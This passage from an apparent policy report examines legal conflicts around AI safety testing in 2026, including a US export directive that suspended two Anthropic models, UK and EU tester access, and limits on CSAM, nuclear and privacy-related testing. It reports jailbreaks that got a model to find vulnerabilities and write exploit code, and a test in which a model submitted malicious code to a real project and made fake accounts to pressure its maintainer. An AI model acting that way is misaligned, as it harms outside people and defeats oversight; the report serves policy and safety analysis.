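For the larger model, the company could offer hosted access to customers and deeper access to vetted researchers, and announce the conditions for publishing the weights. These should include a new test with the safeguards removed and an outside evaluator's view of whether defenders are ready.

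## National security limits on foreign testers

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders test the model on its servers, and several standards encourage this. In 2026 the US government intervened twice to limit which outsiders could do so. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from all foreign nationals. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating for access to one of the models in the June order.

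### The Commerce directive of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

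The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic complied under protest. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet that standard.

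In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not cover Fable 5, but on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick's explanation was that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

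### Two standards for recalling a model

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was serious enough to justify a recall.

Commerce published no criteria, so outsiders have to infer its standard from its actions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. The administration said the report of the bypass came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The implied standard is that one credible report of a bypass, in a model with dangerous hacking skills, justifies withdrawing the model until the developer has fixed the bypass. Fable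 5 had been public for only three days, so Anthropic had little time to fix it.

Anthropic's standard was "defence in depth", which means combining several imperfect safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen conversations, and looked for patterns of misuse in customer data that it kept for 30 days. Anthropic expected people to find narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, but aimed to make a universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, very hard to find. The US government, AISI and several private groups had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic therefore saw no reason for a recall.

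The published evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong. However, CNAS notes that AISI developed a bypass of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic says that bypass wasn't universal either, but skilled testers could clearly make quick progress.

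The government's standard would be hard to apply consistently. The controls lasted 18 days. If testers found one such bypass a month and each led to a recall that long, the model would be offline for 216 days a year. Anthropic's warning that the standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry therefore seems only mildly exaggerated.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

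Both Anthropic and CNAS want to grade bypasses by severity. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others can find the technique. CNAS proposes a similar scale and links it to graded responses, which range from a patch, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to a full shutdown. Limiting access would have been useful in June because it could have kept approved testers working while the public version was offline.

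A scale would have settled the June dispute only if both sides trusted the scorer. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each bypass and test it on other companies' models. That is better than relying on the developer's comparison or a competitor's report.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and officials who fear that foreigners could gain hacking capabilities can reasonably stop the transfer first and judge the technical merits later. This argument is strongest for blueprints or model weights, which nobody can take back. It is weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic could monitor and switch off within hours, although it couldn't recall exploit code that a user had already obtained.

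Before the letter became public, Egan's legal analysis in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority. Under that act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Egan noted that the department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but that a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Egan added that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by publicly explaining the threat, how to remove it and how likely other models were to have the same problem. Egan also warned that without broader safety rules, the department might have only private, one-off orders to use.

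The letter relied on the 2018 act. It also cited a regulation on technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm thought the models' reported hacking skills gave that concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the regulation against people from every country.

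Mayer Brown raised a more basic problem. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department lacked the power to control it. China's draft controls don't restrict online access, so the American order went further on this point.

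Other critics objected to the process. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive a mandatory version of the vetting that the 2 June order had made voluntary. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary that vetting can be, given that Anthropic had previewed the model to the government and cooperated on reducing its risks.

The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should also have restricted similar models from other companies. Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos in capability and met far less political pushback, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The unequal treatment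 supports that suspicion but doesn't prove a motive. Officials had received a report about a bypass of Fable 5 and may not have had one about OpenAI's model.

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other available models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the directive (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A developer needs the same answers to know how to comply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

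Anthropic was still right to obey the order first. Disobeying even a doubtful order carries penalties until a court overturns it or the department withdraws it, and the company could object publicly while it complied.

### The September request and the UK institute

AISI has tested leading models before release since the UK set it up in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model.

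On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described the review as standing policy for every new frontier model. The aim, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

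*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably still use any public version, but it lost the chance to find problems in time for the developers to fix them before release.

Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI is harder to explain. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released the model at the start of the month without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes this to the White House request. But the request was first reported about three weeks after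 the release, and no published account dates it to before the release.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI also tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week that Mythos 5.1 came out. That is evidence against a blanket request already being in force, unless OpenAI ignored it. But the official described a standing policy, which suggests that the government may have made similar requests before.

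AISI was probably kept out simply because the release was US-only. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add others. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* had reported that the government had to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of trusted partners, although the White House called participation voluntary. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government chose to limit the release to US organisations.

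The White House dropped its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the request may have begun earlier.

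### EU access to Mythos 5 and the AI Office's powers

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had negotiated with Anthropic for access to the model, which had been available only to a limited number of approved partners since June. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

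Anthropic granted this access voluntarily. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing under the AI Act. Its tests may help European governments prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but they do not establish that Anthropic complies with the Act.

The Commission's AI Office has legal powers that ENISA lacks. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

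Because the Act covers only models offered in the EU, Anthropic could have argued that Mythos 5 fell outside these powers if it had no European customers. The AI Office could have replied that Fable 5 was on sale in Europe and was built on the same model. Both sides avoided this dispute by negotiating access for ENISA.

The EU Code also calls for independent evaluators, with an exception for signatories that can't find anyone qualified. Such a signatory must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

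The Code doesn't require outside evaluators to be European, so an American developer that can't admit foreigners can appoint an American company or nonprofit. But a national security limit shrinks the pool of experts, and a signatory could cite the shortage to avoid any outside testing. Before doing so, it should show that it looked for domestic evaluators.

### Orders, requests and voluntary commitments

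Developers received these demands in similar language, often from the same officials, but the penalties for refusing were very different.

| Demand | Status | Legal cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's directive of 12 June | Order | Criminal and civil penalties |
| US vetting before release | Voluntary | None |
| White House request about AISI | Request | None |
| AISI's tests before release | Voluntary | None |
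| ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 | Voluntary, after negotiation | None |
| The Code's external evaluators | Commitment by signatories | The developer loses evidence that it complies with the Act |
| An evaluation by the AI Office | Binding rule | A fine |

Anthropic could comply with the June directive and everything else that applied at the time. No binding rule required it to give foreigners access, and it could meet the Code's requirement for outside testing with American evaluators. But the directive interrupted safety work, because foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days, while the company was repairing its safeguards.

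The timing mattered because the AI Office could not use its powers until August. Suppose Commerce had issued the same directive in September, and the AI Office had then demanded access to Fable 5 for its own European staff. If Commerce had refused a licence, Anthropic would have faced a strict conflict, because giving access would have broken US law and refusing would have broken EU law. The AI Office could have removed the conflict by appointing American experts, as Article 92 permits, but Anthropic couldn't have forced it to. In that case, Anthropic should have applied for a licence at once, sent the AI Office all the documents it could lawfully share, and shown each authority the other's demand.

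In September, the White House had made only a request and AISI relied on a voluntary arrangement, so a developer could lawfully have refused either one. It could also have satisfied both by letting US agencies and then AISI test before release.

Even a request can pressure a company that has recently received an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI did so, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic announced voluntary commitments on the day Commerce lifted its controls. It promised US agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

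Those promises built on existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the US government in 2024 and updated them by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the June controls gave every developer a reason to agree to the next request. Developers should record whether they are obeying an order or voluntarily agreeing to a request, and tell the foreign tester which it is. Otherwise the tester can't know whether to ask the company or the government to reconsider.

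### Testing in sequence, by cleared staff or on the developer's premises

Testing in sequence would have suited the September dispute best, because the White House's stated aim was to secure American systems first. Suppose US agencies need 30 days and AISI needs 14. Testing in sequence would delay release until day 44, two weeks later than if both tested at once. The developer can satisfy both governments, but only if it reserves those two weeks.

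This arrangement needs a deadline for the first review. If US agencies take 40 days and the developer plans to release after 44, AISI gets only four days. The developer would then have to delay the release or let AISI start before the US review ends. The developer should agree on the dates with both governments before testing starts, when neither government knows what the tests will find.

Sequencing would have helped less in June, because the directive had no end date and foreigners needed a licence however long they waited. Giving named people access would have suited the situation better. On 26 June Commerce exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees, so it evidently accepted that some foreigners could use Mythos 5 safely.

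Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of every Fable 5 user, but it could easily have checked the identities of 20 AISI testers. Commerce could have licensed those testers on the first day, perhaps on condition that they held British security clearances. A US agency would still have had to decide whether to trust those clearances. Developers can make such a licence easier to grant by keeping an up-to-date list of outside testers, their employers and the access they need, ready to attach to an application.

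Testing on Anthropic's premises would not have satisfied the June directive by itself, because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States. With a licence, it could have reassured officials who feared that a model or its output might leak. The testers would have worked on Anthropic's computers, under its monitoring, and taken away only results that both sides had cleared.

Officials had some reason to care about the testing environment. During AISI's own cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm and has since improved its evaluation security, model isolation and monitoring. The incident is a good reason to require secure test facilities but a poor one to exclude testers by nationality, since several American developers' models also broke into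 real systems during tests.

On-site testing would also make AISI less independent, because Anthropic would control the equipment and could see the tests. AISI could protect its most sensitive tests by having CAISI run them, though national institutes need separate agreements for joint work. For an ordinary pre-release evaluation, the best combination would have been a licence for named AISI staff, a secure connection to Anthropic's servers and a fixed date for the end of the US review. If a model's hacking skills were too dangerous for remote access, those staff could have travelled to Anthropic's offices.

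## Safety tests and records that other laws restrict

Criminal, secrecy and privacy laws can also stop a developer from running a safety test or keeping the records it needs, even when no official has singled the company out. Safety guidance conflicts in particular with the ban on child sexual abuse images, the US law on nuclear secrets and the EU's data protection law.

### Testing for child abuse images without creating any

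The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The growth rate in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) implies a figure of about 13 for the year before. In a published protocol, AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn ask developers and hosting platforms to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make such material.

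The obvious way to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images is to try to make it produce one. If the test succeeds, the tester has created such an image, which is a crime in the UK even if the child is fictional. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Not testing also carries a risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a model that others misuse.

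The UK has gone furthest towards a legal fix. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence for testing whether a model could create prohibited material, or whether someone has adapted it to do so. The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, make it an offence to break them, and charge fees. Ministers want to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

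This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only after the Secretary of State has made the regulations and authorised that tester. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on the conditions, which should prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. A developer without an authorisation commits a crime if it generates an image, however good its reasons.

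*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened the defence beyond images of children to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming. Developers of text models may therefore need an authorisation too.

Testing an open-weight model raises a further problem, because a realistic test would retrain the model, as an offender could, to see whether it then produces abuse images. The 2026 Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or adapt a "thing", including a program, to produce such images, though this offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, but a tester who deliberately adapted a model would fall within the offence's wording. The tester could argue in defence that the purpose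 was to prevent crime, but that defence would not necessarily cover the images, so an authorisation would be much safer.

American developers have no comparable scheme. Federal law prohibits obscene images of children even when no real child exists, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images in 2002, so some images of fictional children may be lawful. This gives testers little protection, because nobody can know before an image appears whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a US ruling that British law would not support. A developer with staff in both countries should check the law in each.

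Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. The case for it is strong, because companies can't fix weaknesses they aren't allowed to find. However, an offender might claim to be a tester. Britain addresses this by approving testers in advance, but that could exclude independent researchers if ministers authorise only a few organisations. A safe harbour also can't make an unwilling company test its models. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is much interested in making its model safer.

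In the EU, a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise the production and possession of child sexual abuse images, including realistic images of fictional children, when someone acts "without right". Under that wording, a member state may create a defence for scientific work but doesn't have to. A developer has to check the law in each country where it tests, because a defence in one member state may not protect its staff in another.

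### Indirect tests for abuse images

Developers can partly assess whether a model could produce child sexual abuse images without generating any. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) notes that removing abuse images from the training data is not enough, because a model can combine its ability to depict children with its ability to depict adult sexual content. A developer can test for each ability separately, using ordinary pictures of children and lawful pictures of adults. If the model has both, the developer should assume that someone could combine them.

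A developer can also disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that screens requests. If the filter stops 990 of 1,000 prohibited requests, the developer learns that ten would have reached the generator, but not how the generator would have responded.

*Evaluation without Generation* assesses a representation of the model itself instead of its output. A platform that hosts thousands of models could use this method to check whether someone has specialised one of them for abuse images, without human reviewers having to look at generated images. The paper argues that even where output tests are legal, they show only what a model produces for chosen prompts, not everything it could produce under attack. But assessing the model alone will sometimes lead a platform to block a harmless one, and it can't show whether the filters around the model work.

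These methods let a developer follow both the protocol and the criminal law, so the two pass the joint-compliance test. A safety standard that required a direct test as proof would strictly conflict with the criminal law wherever the tester had no legal defence. The developer would then have to obey the criminal law and explain what its indirect tests couldn't show. The developer could also remove the model's ability to make any sexual images, though this would prevent some lawful uses.

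### Nuclear tests that the developer cannot mark

The EU Code requires signatories to assess whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts the information needed to make this assessment well. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Sharing such data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can lead to prison.

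Suppose a developer's physicist asks a model 100 questions about weapon design. Without access to classified information, the physicist can't reliably tell which answers are right. A right answer may also contain Restricted Data that the physicist has no clearance to hold.

US officials have long treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a classified document. In 1979 the government used this theory to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that was based on public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the theory was lawful. How the theory applies to text from an AI model is also unclear, and a developer would be unwise to risk a court case to find out.

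OpenAI and Anthropic have handled these restrictions differently. OpenAI said in its December 2024 safety report on its o1 model that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its tests for nuclear risks, which limited what it could assess. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it ran no such tests itself and left them to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance.

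That guidance can still improve a model's safeguards. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list, without holding the secrets behind it, to build a classifier that sorted conversations with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. It announced the classifier in August 2025.

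The arrangement leaves the developer little to tell a foreign regulator. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer could name the agency that tested the model and the version tested, describe its own safeguards, and give full results from its own unclassified tests. It could include the agency's overall conclusion if the agency agreed. It could not supply the NNSA's questions, the model's answers or the marking scheme, and it probably wouldn't have them anyway.

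The Code's exception for national security law prevents a strict conflict here. One could still arise if the AI Office used its statutory powers to demand classified transcripts that the developer held. A developer can reduce that risk by leaving such transcripts at the government laboratory.

The AI Office then has to trust a foreign government's judgement about one of the most serious risks in the Code. It could appoint its own experts to test the model, perhaps from France, which has nuclear weapons. French secrecy law would limit what they could report, but the AI Office would have a second opinion. A 1958 defence agreement already lets the United States share some nuclear weapons information with the British government, so Britain's AISI could in principle learn more than the AI Office if both governments agreed.

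A developer should also write a plan for accidents. If an ordinary red-teamer gets what looks like a real weapon design from a model, they should stop, avoid copying the answer and contact the Department of Energy through a channel agreed in advance. Pasting the answer into a bug report could spread it to hundreds of employees.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. An attacker might ask for one harmless-looking piece of code at a time, from several accounts, then assemble the pieces. A developer that deletes each conversation immediately can't see the pattern. It also can't go back through its records after an incident, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach.

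The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies keep records of personal data, which prompts often contain, such as a patient's symptoms or a bank customer's debts. A company must have a specific purpose for keeping the data, keep only what that purpose requires and delete the data when it is no longer needed for that purpose.

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the model that the Commerce Department's order soon took offline. Many business customers had "zero data retention" contracts, under which Anthropic did not keep their conversations. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* advised companies that this rule overrode their existing agreements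 and that they could not opt out.

Anthropic's purpose was specific enough for the GDPR. The company promised to use the data only for safety and not to train new models, and it logged every time an employee looked at the data. But the purpose was Anthropic's, not its customers'. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on a customer's instructions is a "processor", and it generally becomes a "controller", with wider duties, once it decides to keep the data for its own purposes. Anthropic would then need its own legal basis, most likely a "legitimate interest". It must weigh that interest against those of the people whose data it keeps, including the bank customer, who may never have heard of Anthropic.

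Necessity is harder to show. Anthropic argued that these models needed safeguards that work over a "retained window of usage data", according to Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*. That is plausible for attacks spread over several sessions, but necessity under the GDPR also depends on whether the company could achieve the same result with less intrusion. Anthropic changed the policy less than three months after the launch. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI had already announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

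Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in cloud accounts they control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems check a rolling window of conversations for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

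That interim offer weakens the claim that Anthropic needed everyone's data. If it could safely serve these customers for months without keeping their conversations, it did not strictly need to store them for 30 days. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a large bank is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous account, but that supports different rules for different customers, not the blanket rule the company introduced in June.

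The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping personal data, so a developer has to justify the period it chooses. Suppose an attacker splits an attack into six requests and sends one every five days. The requests span 25 days, so a developer that keeps data for 30 days can see all six together, while one that keeps it for seven days never sees more than two. If the attacker waits 12 days between requests, even the 30-day period covers only three at a time. A longer period will always catch some attacks that a shorter one misses, so a developer that considered only detection could justify keeping data forever.

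A developer should therefore measure how much each extra week of data helps it detect misuse. It could take 200 confirmed cases and check how many it would have detected with 7, 14 and 30 days of data. If the figures were 150, 185 and 188, the last 16 days would have added only three cases, and the developer would struggle to justify those extra days unless the three cases were very serious.

The exceptions to a retention period matter as much as the period itself. Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and a commenter on lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, read this as permission to keep data indefinitely. That reading is probably too pessimistic, but the wording is vague enough to allow it. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5's 30-Day Retention*, Anthropic can keep conversations that break its usage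 policy for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. It makes sense to keep suspicious conversations longer than ordinary ones, but the developer should list the reasons for doing so and set a maximum period for each.

Storing the data with the customer doesn't remove the GDPR's requirements either. The customer still has to justify the storage, tell its employees about it and delete the data on time. The arrangement is also less safe, because warnings about misuse go to the customer, which helps if someone has stolen a password but not if the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic should check customers carefully before it gives up its own review, and keep the power to suspend an account when its automated systems find serious misuse.

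Misuse monitoring is in tension with the GDPR, but a developer can monitor for misuse and still comply by limiting monitoring to a narrow purpose, using evidence to decide how long it keeps the data, and treating customers with unusually sensitive data separately.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

EU lawmakers have themselves reconciled data protection with another safety demand, testing for bias. The company with the hiring tool would need to know applicants' ethnic origins to check whether the tool marks down those of a particular origin, but the GDPR prohibits companies from processing such data without a special exception. The same restriction covers data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex, so the company could check for bias against women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

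The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception that let them use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus replaced it with a broader permission that also covers companies that use AI systems, and systems that are not high-risk. The processing must still be strictly necessary, and a company can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The company must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not share it with other companies, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.

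The hiring-tool company should therefore start with invented applications, such as 1,000 pairs that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. If the scores within pairs differ, the company has found the bias without collecting anyone's ethnic origin. If they don't, the tool might still be biased because of details that the invented applications lack, such as a real applicant's postcode or school. The company would then have a good argument for asking a sample of real applicants for their ethnic origin, testing the tool on that sample and deleting the answers afterwards.

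### Who can remove each obstacle

A developer can resolve the retention problem alone, because the GDPR lets it decide how long to store data and how to design the monitoring. It can't resolve the problem of nuclear-risk testing alone, but the solution doesn't require a new statute. The US government can test the model under existing law, decide which results to release and negotiate with allied governments over the rest.

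Only a legislature can reliably protect a developer that tests directly for abuse images. Prosecutors could promise not to charge good-faith testers, as the US Justice Department did for cybersecurity researchers in 2022. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn cites that promise as a precedent but still asks Congress for a law. She is right to ask for one, because a later administration could withdraw a federal promise, which wouldn't bind state prosecutors anyway.

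Britain's scheme could help developers based in other countries before their own legislatures act. Once the regulations are in place, a company with an authorised team in London could test a model there, keep every image inside the secure facility and send only the scores and the repaired safeguards to its other offices. An American company would first need legal advice on whether its US staff could direct the work, because a British authorisation gives them no defence under American law.

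## Correcting bias and the demand for neutral output

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to correct bias they find in their models. Since July 2025, the US government has treated some corrections as ideological distortion and has asked for "neutral" or "truthful" output instead. Most of the American demands are proposals or orders to federal agencies, so they bind developers less than people might assume from the public argument about them.

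### Bias duties in Europe and neutrality orders in the United States

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the hiring-tool company to look for discriminatory bias in its data and act on it. The article also covers biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no numerical limit on bias.

Signatories to the EU Code must always assess four systemic risks from general-purpose models, including manipulation, and must consider fundamental rights when they look for others. The Code does not specify which political views a model may express.

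The American policy began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. It also criticises a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them.

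In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vendors can meet much of this requirement by providing documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. The order binds the agencies, so a developer has to comply only if it sells to them.

The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. That March, NIST had already removed "AI fairness" from its agreement with the members of its AI safety consortium and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The 2023 framework lists managing harmful bias among the features of trustworthy AI. Because the framework is voluntary, deleting that passage would remove a recommendation but would not stop anyone from testing for bias.

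In December 2025, a second executive order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the main federal law against deceiving consumers, which the FTC enforces, pre-empts state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI law as an example.

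### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The FTC's proposed statement, released on 1 July 2026, would treat a company as deceptive if it steered its system towards an undisclosed objective instead of the one users request or reasonably expect. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that, in Colorado, a company might suppress a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes between groups, and that complying with state law would be no defence.

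According to the text of the proposal reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may also be able to avoid deception by making truthful statements about its model's aims.

The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register lists the statement as a proposal and gives no effective date. Even a final statement would only set out how the agency reads an existing law. The agency would still have to prove deception in each case, which it has little experience of doing in this area. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one was a more traditional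 case over a company's misleading claims about its chatbot.

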